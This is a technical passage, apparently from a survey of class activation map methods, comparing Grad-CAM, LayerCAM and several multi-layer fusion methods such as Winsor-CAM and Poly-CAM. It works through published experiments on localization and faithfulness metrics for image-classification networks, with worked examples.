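- HiResCAM adds 64 random numbers at each cell. They mostly cancel, leaving values that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 8.
- LayerCAM keeps only the positive ones, which can't cancel. If the noise follows a normal distribution, each channel adds 0.4 on average, so the cells scatter around 25.5 with a standard deviation of 4.7.
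- Grad-CAM first averages over the feature map. With 224 by 224 cells, this makes the noise 224 times smaller.

Real activations aren't all 1, and LayerCAM's noise background grows in proportion to them. With noisy gradients, the map therefore approaches a plain sum of the feature maps. In an early layer, that sum is a sharp picture of edges and textures that has little to do with the class. Real gradients aren't pure noise, but the calculation shows that the feature maps alone can make a LayerCAM map sharp. A simple check is to compute the map for an unrelated class at the same layer. Edges that light up in both maps are weak evidence about either class.

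Gradient truncation removes some of this background. When Dong and colleagues applied it to LayerCAM on the surface defects, the score rose and then fell as the threshold increased, as it did for Grad-CAM.

### Uses outside ordinary photographs

LayerCAM is easy to apply because it needs no retraining and only one backward pass. The PyTorch libraries pytorch-grad-cam and *TorchCAM* (Fernandez, 2020) both implement it. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) uses it on retinal photographs in a system that grades diabetic eye disease, and combines maps from early and late layers to get finer detail than Grad-CAM provides.

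Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, tested LayerCAM on sound. Their network identifies speakers from spectrograms, which plot a recording's frequencies over time. To score a heatmap, they masked the input step by step in the order of the map's values and measured how the network's performance changed. Grad-CAM gave better maps than LayerCAM at the deepest layer but worse ones at shallower layers.

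This result agrees with the VOC results and extends them, because the test measures the effect on the network instead of overlap with an outline. However, Xu and colleagues print the LayerCAM formula without a ReLU on the gradients, which makes it HiResCAM with a ReLU at the end. If their code follows that formula, the advantage at shallower layers comes from weighting each position separately, not from LayerCAM's rule of discarding negative gradients.

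## Grid-image experiments comparing three depths of a network

Comparisons between heatmap methods often change the method and the layer at the same time. Grad-CAM usually targets the last convolutional layer, while many other methods trace the class score back to the pixels. If Grad-CAM does better, the reason may be its layer rather than its formula. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the two effects by running eleven methods at the same three depths of VGG11 and ResNet18.

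### How much of the network a map explains

Choosing a target layer divides a network into two parts:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\left(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\right)$$

The first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, runs from the image $x$ to the target layer, and $f_{\text{explain}}$ runs from there to the class score. A heatmap method treats $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing and explains only what $f_{\text{explain}}$ does with its output. If the target is the image itself, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and the method has to explain the whole network.

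At the last layer of ResNet18, $f_{\text{explain}}$ consists of average pooling and one layer of weights. In VGG11, a shallower version of VGG-16, it consists of max pooling and three fully connected layers. All the convolutions belong to $f_{\text{pre}}$, so a last-layer map shows which cells the classification head relied on, but not how the pixels made those cells active. Explaining the classification head is much easier than explaining the whole network, because the convolutions have already turned edges and colours into responses to object parts such as heads and wheels.

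Rao and colleagues tested each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the maps with bilinear interpolation. Each test image contains four photographs, and the table gives the number of cells per photograph.

| Depth | VGG11 | Cells per photograph | ResNet18 | Cells per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| input | image | 224 × 224 | image | 224 × 224 |
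| middle | fifth convolution | 28 × 28 | second stage | 28 × 28 |
| last | eighth convolution | 14 × 14 | fourth stage | 7 × 7 |

### Four photographs in one image

Scoring a heatmap against an object's outline assumes that the network used only the object, but a network may recognize a boat partly by the water. The grid pointing game, which Böhle and two colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this assumption. It combines four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, 448 pixels wide, and a heatmap is made for each class. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified individually with at least 0.99 confidence.

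The localization score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the right photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph that shows the class, and $A^+(p)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, or 0 if that value is negative. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its values evenly scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 heatmaps per depth, one for each of the four classes in each of the 500 grid images.

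The score does not measure detail within a photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A map scores 1 whether it is bright only on a bird's eye or only on the empty sky next to the bird. Even a heatmap of 2 by 2 cells could get a perfect score if the enlargement kept its hard edges. The score measures how strongly a map is tied to the class, which is only half of the tradeoff between early and late layers.

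A low score doesn't always mean the method failed. One grid image contained two breeds of dog. The network had classified each dog correctly in separate images, but in the grid, features of the second dog affected the network's score for the first breed. A map that highlights both dogs may then accurately show what the network did.

VGG11 handles the larger image by sliding its fully connected layers over the last feature maps and averaging the results. But only four of the 64 window positions (8 by 8) contain exactly one photograph.

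### Cutting off the other photographs

Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which the other photographs cannot affect the score. Each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own copy of the classification head. Any positive heatmap value outside the correct photograph is therefore wrong. The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling that class. They evaluated those two corners in 1,000 grid images, again giving 2,000 heatmaps.

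For example, suppose one channel responds to dogs, each photograph has a single cell, and the head for the top left photograph produces the class score.

| Photograph | Value | Gradient | Grad-CAM map | Value × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top left, dog | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| top right, car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left, boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right, dog | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

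Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1 and applies this weight everywhere, so half of its map falls on a dog that had no effect, and its score is 0.5. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives a score of 1. The experiments showed the same pattern at the last layer, where every method with one weight per channel did worse on DiFull than on ordinary grid images because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have this problem.

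This failure doesn't affect an ordinary ResNet at its last layer, where the gradient is constant within each feature map. It can affect networks that treat positions differently, such as VGG. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, a longer version of the study, that the failure could matter in practice when a network has learned to look at one fixed region. They also call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, since random speckles would also score well if they stayed inside the right photograph.

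A milder variant, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutions on the whole grid image. Pixels in a strip just across the border can then affect a photograph's score. In VGG11, this strip is 59 pixels wide, as determined by the kernel sizes and strides. The results were very similar to those on DiFull.

### Scores at the input, middle and last layer

On ordinary grid images, the methods with one weight per channel improved from the input to the last layer. At the input, their median score was below 0.25, and their maps showed edges in all four photographs regardless of the class. The input has only red, green and blue channels, so three weights can favour a colour but not an object such as a dog. The median can fall below chance without the maps avoiding the right photograph. If a map ignores the class, its scores for the four photographs add up to 1, so one very bright photograph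 can push the other three below the average of 0.25.

These scores support Selvaraju and colleagues' observation, made by eye, that Grad-CAM gets worse at earlier layers. They also show that averaging the gradients isn't the only cause. Input times gradient, another of the eleven methods, is the HiResCAM formula before the ReLU, so it doesn't average over cells. It still did badly at the input and middle layers, and at the input its positive values were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. Rao and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients.

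At the last layer, input times gradient localized about as well as Grad-CAM. On ResNet18 this follows from the formulas, because both methods give the CAM map, apart from how they treat negative values. The agreement on VGG11 is more informative, because its fully connected layers can give each cell a different gradient. Integrated gradients also did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Rao and colleagues concluded that methods with a reputation for noise can match Grad-CAM when applied at the same layer.

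Every activation-based method except LayerCAM improved with depth in all the tests. LayerCAM could not improve on DiFull because it already localized perfectly at the input, where the gradients for the disconnected photographs are zero. On ordinary grid images, its input-layer maps were weak and noisy. At VGG11's last layer, LayerCAM was among the methods that still localized poorly on about half of the images, while input times gradient did well. Since these two methods differ mainly in that LayerCAM discards negative gradients, this suggests that discarding them loses some class information.

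Occlusion, which covers patches and measures how the score changes, also improved with depth on ordinary grid images, but its DiFull scores fell slightly. Its patch was 16 pixels wide at the input, 7% of a photograph's width. At ResNet18's last layer, the patch was 5 cells wide, 71% of a photograph's width, so many patches overlapped two photographs.

Rao and colleagues found similar trends on CIFAR10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, using a shortened VGG11. They also tried 3 by 3 grids, where the chance score is 0.11, and found generally lower scores.

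### Blurring a pixel-level map

If noise spoils the maps at the input, blurring them should help. Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated-gradients and input-times-gradient maps with a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG11, wider kernels gave higher scores. With a 257-pixel kernel, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though the input maps had to explain the whole network.

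An invented example shows how blurring can change the score so much. Suppose the pixel values are independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0.1 on the right photograph and −0.1 on the other three. The score counts only positive values. Nearly half of the pixels on the wrong photographs are positive by chance, so the score is 0.30. Averaging each pixel over the surrounding 400 pixels makes the noise 20 times smaller. Most values on the wrong photographs are then negative, and the score rises to 0.99.

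Blurring also made the method succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores, which is 1 if both sets of scores rank the heatmaps in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table compares Grad-CAM at the last layer with the two other methods at the input and includes two deeper networks from the 2023 version.

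| Method at the input | Network | No blur | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
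| Input times gradient | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient | ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For integrated gradients on VGG11, the correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.80 at a width of 129 pixels, then drops to 0.71 at 257, the width at which the method beat Grad-CAM. The correlation compares scores rather than maps, so two methods could both score 0.9 on a photograph of a dog while one highlights the head and the other the tail. Rao and colleagues found that the maps looked alike in the examples they compared, though the blurred maps were somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's.

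The 129-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, almost exactly the width of the effective receptive field that Kim and colleagues measured for the last feature maps of VGG-16. The comparison is rough, because the neighbouring settings were half and twice as wide and the networks differ. But the match makes sense, because in a VGG network the products of pixels and gradients add up to the score, apart from the layers' constants. Summing them over the area that a cell in a late layer responds to should therefore give roughly that cell's contribution.

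The unblurred map has a value for every pixel, but on this test its tie to the class becomes clear only after averaging over regions nearly as large as those of a last-layer map. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a map that is both sharp and tied to the class. Like Kim and colleagues' Gaussian upsampling, a blur this wide merges equally bright spots less than about 64 pixels apart, over a quarter of a photograph's width. The blurred map's advantage is that it covers the whole network instead of just the head.

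The test also can't show whether the lost pixel detail was correct, because it doesn't measure where values fall within a photograph. Blurring lowers the score only when values spread across a border. On DiFull, where an unblurred input map scores almost perfectly, blurring lowered the score slightly. If the blur treats everything outside the image as zero, the score of a map that evenly filled one photograph would fall from 1 to about 0.89 with the 129-pixel kernel and to about 0.78 with the 257-pixel one.

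### Why blurring helps less with batch normalization

Unlike the standard VGG11, ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which centre each channel's values around zero, then rescale them and add a constant. On ResNet18, blurring still improved integrated gradients but not input times gradient.

Rao and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the products. Whether an input counts for or against a class depends on both its own sign and the sign of its weight. Centring makes the input's sign largely arbitrary and moves the information about whether the channel helps the class into the layer's constants. Input times gradient leaves those constants out, so summing it over a region no longer gives the region's contribution.

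The experiment was repeated on a VGG11 with batch normalization to test the explanation. Wider kernels no longer gave a systematic improvement for input times gradient, just as on ResNet18. This is good evidence for the explanation because the two versions of VGG11 are otherwise so similar. Integrated gradients probably work better because their values add up to the full difference in score between the image and the baseline, so none of that difference is left to the constants. Even so, their correlation with Grad-CAM peaks at 0.63 on ResNet18 and 0.48 on ResNet152, lower than on VGG.

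### Every depth of seven networks

The 2023 version added VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, and scored the methods at many more depths. Input times gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the last layer. Grad-CAM localized poorly until close to the last layer, so moving its target layer back even moderately can remove most of its ability to localize. Rao and colleagues see a tradeoff, because maps from earlier layers explain more of the network but often localize badly.

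Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind Relevance-CAM's weights, seemed to avoid the tradeoff and localized well at every depth, including the input. But this depended on a parameter $\gamma$, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions get in the backward pass. Values up to 0.01 gave poor localization, particularly at the input. Rao and colleagues think high values work because they preserve the signs the cells had at the last layer. If so, a sharp LRP map is tied to the class mostly through the last layer, and it leaves out negative contributions from the layers in between.

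They also built a case in which this fails badly by adding a layer to the DiFull setup. The layer sums the activity from the disconnected photographs twice, once with a positive sign and once with a negative sign. The two sums cancel, so the network's output stays the same, but the LRP rule that follows only positive contributions assigned nearly all the evidence to these photographs, which had no effect on the score.

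### Repeats and criticism from 2025 and 2026

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison at the input and the last layer on five networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They added noise to each grid image 100 times and counted only pixels that reliably stayed among the map's top values. On ResNet-18, CAM, Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and their relatives did worse than chance at the input. At the last layer, CAM and Grad-CAM were nearly perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted. Under stronger noise, the other methods in this family, including LayerCAM, fell below chance at the last layer too.

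Most methods localized well at the last layer, which agrees with the earlier results, but the transformer, ViT-B/16, was harder. Only RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the effects, balanced localization and robustness well on it. RISE had done poorly in the 2022 study. The scoring may explain the difference, because random masks leave faint positive values all over a map, and a score that counts only the top pixels ignores them.

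A more basic problem is that the grid score depends on how the last layer was trained. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, constructed two classification layers that give identical probabilities for every image, yet LRP maps from the two scored 65.7% and 11.9%. The trick is to add the same numbers to the weights of every class. If each weight $w^c_k$ becomes $w^c_k + d_k$, all the class scores change equally and the probabilities stay the same, but the CAM heatmap changes to

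$$M^c_{ij} + \sum_k d_k A^k_{ij}$$

The added term is the same for every class, so it can brighten all four photographs at once. Last-layer Grad-CAM on a ResNet has the same weakness.

Ordinary training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, doesn't penalize such a shift. Gairola and colleagues instead trained new last layers for frozen ResNet-50 networks with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately. The LRP score rose from 52% to 92% for a network pre-trained with DINO, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Grad-CAM didn't improve consistently. A grid score therefore depends on both the method and the classification layer, and comparing depths is safest within a single trained network.

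Schiele is a co-author of all four of these studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Other recent work uses related tests. *DAVE* (2026) applies the grid pointing game to vision transformers, but it scores enlarged patch-level maps alongside pixel-level ones, so it again compares maps of different resolutions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the ordinary pointing game, which scores only a map's brightest point. After it averaged every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the leading methods' scores moved closer together, and Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and a version of LRP led on ResNet-50. The averaging equalizes resolution but not depth, so this test complements the same-layer comparison.

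## Combining heatmaps from several layers

Fusion combines heatmaps from several layers into one and aims to keep the class information from the late maps and the spatial detail from the early ones. The main methods add the values at each pixel, take the largest, or multiply them.

Three invented pixels show how much the choice matters. The values are those of an early and a late map after upsampling.

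| Pixel | Early map | Late map | Sum | Maximum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| edge of the object | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| edge in the background | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| plain interior of the object | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The maximum, which LayerCAM uses, keeps all three pixels and makes the background edge as bright as the object's edge. The sum makes the object's edge much brighter than the other two pixels but leaves the background edge brighter than the interior. The product almost removes the background edge, but it also removes the interior. Only the late map by itself makes both object pixels bright and the background dark.

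A product also shrinks the bright region when all the maps agree. With five layers, a pixel with a value of 0.9 in every map gets 0.59, while a pixel with 0.5 in every map gets 0.03. The first pixel is 1.8 times as bright as the second in each map, but about 19 times as bright in the product.

If a method multiplies the maps, the scale of each map doesn't affect the normalized result. Doubling all the values in one map doubles the product everywhere, and normalization cancels the change. In a sum, the doubled map would count twice as much, so a method that adds maps needs a way to weight each layer.

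### Adding the maps

Meng, Huang and colleagues (*Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, 2019) computed Grad-CAM at several layers and added the results. They also replaced the usual classifier with several small ones, each separating the chosen class from one other class, and averaged the maps. In a preliminary test with ordinary Grad-CAM, averaging the maps from the three best class pairs raised the mIoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 27.2% to 40.1%, so adding layers accounted for only part of the method's improvement.

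Combi-CAM, a more recent method, adds the maps without weighting them. Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026) applied it to a network that estimates where a photograph was taken. The network is based on EfficientNet-B4, which has 32 blocks of layers. Combi-CAM computes a Grad-CAM map at the last layer of every block and enlarges the maps to image size before adding them.

The idea came from examining each block's heatmap separately. For an aerial photograph of Paris, the heatmaps highlighted the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onwards (counting from 0), and the highlighted area spread out in the last blocks. Before normalization, the highest value in any map was at block 22, and the last block's maximum was much lower. Faget and colleagues concluded that blocks 22 to 29 contributed more to the network's decision than the last block did.

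The peak values don't show this. The output of block 22 affects the prediction only by passing through the last block. A map concentrated on one tower also has a higher peak than one that spreads the same total over a whole city. In the standard EfficientNet-B4, block 22 shrinks the grid for the last time, to 32 image pixels per cell, and spreading the score over a quarter as many cells tends to raise the value of each one.

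Blocks 22 to 29 had the highest values in the Paris picture, so they probably account for much of the brightness in its summed Combi-CAM map. These blocks all have the same coarse grid as the last block, so the map's sharper focus on the tower may come from using slightly earlier layers rather than layers with finer grids.

The evaluation consists of five photographs, with no numerical score. The most interesting ones show the Eiffel Tower and its replicas in Las Vegas and Madrid. The network placed the Las Vegas replica correctly but the Madrid one in Paris. The Combi-CAM map included some of the surroundings for Las Vegas but concentrated on the tower for Madrid. Faget and colleagues infer that the network erred by relying on the tower alone. Covering the tower and checking whether the guess changes would test this.

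Simply adding heatmaps from different layers can also make results worse. For example, the segmentation score fell when Dong and colleagues added Grad-CAM maps from all stages of VGG-16.

### Winsor-CAM: weighting the layers

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, try to solve this problem by giving each layer a weight:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer, and enlarge all the maps to the size of the largest one.
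2. Give each layer a score $\Gamma_i$, which is the average of its Grad-CAM channel weights. Discard layers whose score is zero or negative. (A variant uses the largest channel weight instead of the average.)
3. Choose a percentile $p$ and reduce any score above that percentile of the positive scores to the percentile's value, $T$. Statisticians call this kind of clipping Winsorization.
4. Rescale the scores to between 0.1 and 1.
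5. Multiply each map by its layer's rescaled score and add up the results.

The rescaling uses the smallest and largest positive scores from before the clipping:

$$\tilde{\Gamma}_i = 0.1 + 0.9 \, \frac{\min(\Gamma_i, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}$$

Suppose five layers have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20.

| Percentile | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
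| p = 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| p = 50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| p = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $p = 100$ there is no clipping and layer 5 dominates. At $p = 0$ all the layers with positive scores count equally. Wall and colleagues present $p$ as a setting the user can adjust, where low values bring out edges and textures from early layers and high values bring out whole objects from late ones. This works only if the late layers have the highest scores.

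The layer scores are also somewhat arbitrary. If a layer's outputs were multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights divided by ten, a network with ReLUs would compute the same thing. The layer's Grad-CAM map wouldn't change either, because the larger activations and smaller gradients would cancel out. But the layer's Winsor-CAM score is an average of gradients, so it would fall to a tenth.

Wall and colleagues tested six networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs that contain only one class. They used Otsu's method to turn each map into a region, then compared that region with the object's outline. The table gives the mean IoU on correctly classified photographs.

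| Network | Last layer | Plain average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best p for each picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG-16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |

Winsor-CAM beats the last layer on five of the six networks, but the comparison is unfair. For each picture, Wall and colleagues tried eleven values of $p$ and kept the one whose heatmap best matched the true outline. They describe this as simulating an expert who adjusts $p$, but an expert doesn't have the outline. They also chose $p$ separately for each measure, so a picture's best scores on different measures can come from different heatmaps.

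For DenseNet121, they also report scores with a fixed $p$ on both PASCAL VOC and PolypGen, a set of bowel images in which doctors look for growths called polyps.

| DenseNet121 map | IoU, PASCAL VOC | IoU, polyps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| last layer | 0.390 | 0.313 |
| plain average of the last block | 0.425 | 0.341 |
| plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.265 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 | 0.442 | 0.325 |
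| Winsor-CAM, p = 90 | 0.445 | 0.348 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 100 | 0.443 | 0.344 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each picture | 0.468 | 0.367 |

Clipping, the step that gives Winsor-CAM its name, has little effect. The best fixed $p$ scores only 0.002 higher than no clipping ($p = 0$) on PASCAL VOC and 0.004 higher on the polyp data. Discarding the layers with zero or negative scores helps much more. This is the only difference between the plain average of all layers and Winsor-CAM at $p = 0$, and it adds 0.014 on PASCAL VOC and 0.060 on the polyp data.

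Finer grids don't explain most of the gain over the last layer. On PASCAL VOC, averaging only the layers of the last block, which all have the same 7 by 7 grid, raises the score from 0.390 to 0.425. Adding every earlier layer raises it by only another 0.003. On the polyp images, adding the earlier layers makes the plain average much worse.

The last-layer baseline may also be unusually weak in DenseNet121. In this network, each layer's output joins the outputs of the layers before it, and the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the classifier. If Wall and colleagues used only that convolution's output, their last-layer map leaves out 97% of the channels. This would explain why DenseNet121 is the only one of the six networks in which a plain average outperforms the last layer.

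They also measured faithfulness by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores the sharp pixels in order of their heatmap values, highest first. The score is the average confidence in the class during this process, so higher is better. Deletion blurs the pixels in the same order, and lower is better. On PASCAL VOC, fixed values of $p$ gave DenseNet121 insertion scores of 0.636 to 0.643, compared with 0.623 for the last layer. But the plain average of all layers scored 0.648, and it also did slightly better on deletion than every fixed $p$.

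Wall and colleagues have stronger evidence in their comparison with FullGrad, an older method that adds gradient contributions from all layers. Even the worst fixed $p$ scores better than FullGrad on every measure they used, including IoU (0.441 against 0.433).

### Poly-CAM: refining the late map step by step

Poly-CAM multiplies maps but avoids losing the plain interior of objects. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, start with a heatmap from the last layer, enlarge it to the grid of an earlier layer and multiply it by a map from that layer. They repeat this until they reach the first block of the network. If $P_l$ is the combined map at layer $l$ and $w_{l,k}$ the weight of channel $k$, each step is

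$$P_l = N\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_{l,k} A^k_l\right)\right) \odot \mathrm{up}\left(P_{l+1}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{up}$ stands for bilinear upsampling and $\odot$ for multiplication cell by cell.

The function $N$ normalizes the early map locally. It divides each value by the average of its block, the group of cells covering the same area as one cell of the later map. The invented example below has blocks of four cells and leaves out the smoothing between neighbouring blocks.

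| Block | Later map | Early map | After local normalization | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| edge of the object | 0.8 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.4, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| edge in the background | 0.1 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| plain interior of the object | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

Each block's average in the product equals its value in the later map. The early map therefore determines only how that value is spread within the block, and the interior stays bright even though the early map has almost no activity there. When Englebert and colleagues left out the local normalization, the maps shrank to small, high-contrast features such as eyes, mouths and beaks. They show this in example images but report no scores for it.

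The channel weights don't use gradients, which avoids the noise that gradients bring into early layers. Instead, each channel's feature map serves as a mask on the photograph, and the weight depends on how the mask changes the class probability. There are three versions:

- The increase version shows the network only the part of the picture where the channel is active, and uses the resulting probability as the weight. This rule comes from an earlier method called Score-CAM.
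- The decrease version hides that part and uses the loss of probability as the weight, or zero if the probability rises.
- The combined version adds the increase and the loss, and replaces a negative total with zero.

Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "ox". One channel responds to the ox's head and another to the meadow.

| Channel | Probability with only its region visible | Probability with its region hidden | Increase weight | Decrease weight | Combined weight |
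| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| head | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| meadow | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing the meadow around an ox makes the ox slightly harder to recognize, even though a meadow alone doesn't look like an ox. This fits the maps of Englebert and colleagues, where the decrease version highlighted context more often and, in one picture, assigned part of a mountain to the class "barn".

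Poly-CAM is slow. The five layers it uses in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total, so the combined version requires classifying 2,944 masked copies of each image, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Like Grad-CAM, Poly-CAM also gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, which suits channels in early layers poorly.

Englebert and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better. The table includes RISE and Zoom-CAM, which combines gradients and activations from several layers.

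| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| RISE | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Poly-CAM, increase | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Poly-CAM, decrease | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Poly-CAM, combined | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The combined version ties for first on both networks, with Zoom-CAM on VGG-16 and with RISE on ResNet-50. It can produce a much finer map than RISE without scoring worse, but the scores don't show that it is more faithful than the best existing methods.

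The next table compares single-layer maps with fused maps to show what each layer adds. Both use the combined weights. The single maps use only the named layer, while the fused maps include every layer from the last one back to the named one.

| Earliest layer | VGG-16, fused | VGG-16, single | ResNet-50, fused | ResNet-50, single |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| last | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
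| one stage earlier | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| two stages earlier | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| three stages earlier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| four stages earlier | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

On VGG-16, combining heatmaps from several layers clearly works better than using an early layer alone, but most of the improvement comes from adding a single layer. The three finest maps together add only 0.01.

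On ResNet-50, a single 14 by 14 map from the second-to-last stage scores as well as the full five-layer fusion. This seems to conflict with the finding by Selvaraju and colleagues that Grad-CAM fails to pick out the right animal at layers before the last stage of a ResNet. But the weights here come from masking instead of gradients, and most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a map can score well without separating two classes in one picture.

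Englebert and colleagues warn that insertion and deletion create unnatural images, and they call visual inspection the gold standard. Visual inspection is a questionable standard for a method meant to produce sharp maps, because a map that highlights the spots on a salamander, as theirs does, looks more convincing than a blob over its body, whether or not the prediction depended on the spots. Their maps also passed a weight randomization test on VGG-16, but as with CAMERAS, this doesn't confirm the finest details.

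### RefineCAM: multiplying everything

RefineCAM is a plain product, without local normalization. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, take any heatmap method, apply it at an early layer $l$ and at the chosen layers after it, enlarge all the maps to image size and multiply them:

$$L^c_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \geq l} L^c_{l'}$$

They compare multiplying the maps to a logical AND, because a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. They acknowledge that the product can't recover anything that one of the maps has missed.

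To judge heatmaps, Domeniconi and colleagues made pictures for which the correct heatmap was known. They placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which are crowded with small figures. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position, and some were very small. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so a network couldn't use the background to guess the class. The correct heatmap consisted of the shape's pixels.

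The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, which is good evidence that they relied on the shapes. But they may not have used every pixel of a shape. Three corners may be enough to identify a triangle, and a map that marked only the corners would then be faithful but score badly against the full shape.

Domeniconi and colleagues used these pictures to test which common heatmap scores can be trusted. They ran ten heatmap methods on four networks, measured each map's similarity to the true shape, and checked which scores tracked that similarity. They repeated this on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the ground truth on both sets.

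Average Drop, the confidence lost when a heatmap masks its own picture, is easy to fool. A map with the value 1 everywhere hides nothing, so it gets a perfect score. This casts further doubt on Extended-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM, which Kim and colleagues measured with Average Drop. (The printed formula divides the loss by the confidence on the masked picture instead of the original. If the code does the same, a few pictures with very low masked confidence would dominate the average, and the standard version might do better.)

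The score that tracked the true shapes best was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed. It combines three quantities:

- ROAD compares two ways of removing pixels, starting with the brightest in the heatmap or with the darkest. A faithful map should make the class probability fall much faster when the brightest pixels go first.
- Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new heatmap of the masked picture.
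- Complexity is the average brightness of the map. Lower is better.

ARCC is their harmonic mean, with complexity subtracted from 1:

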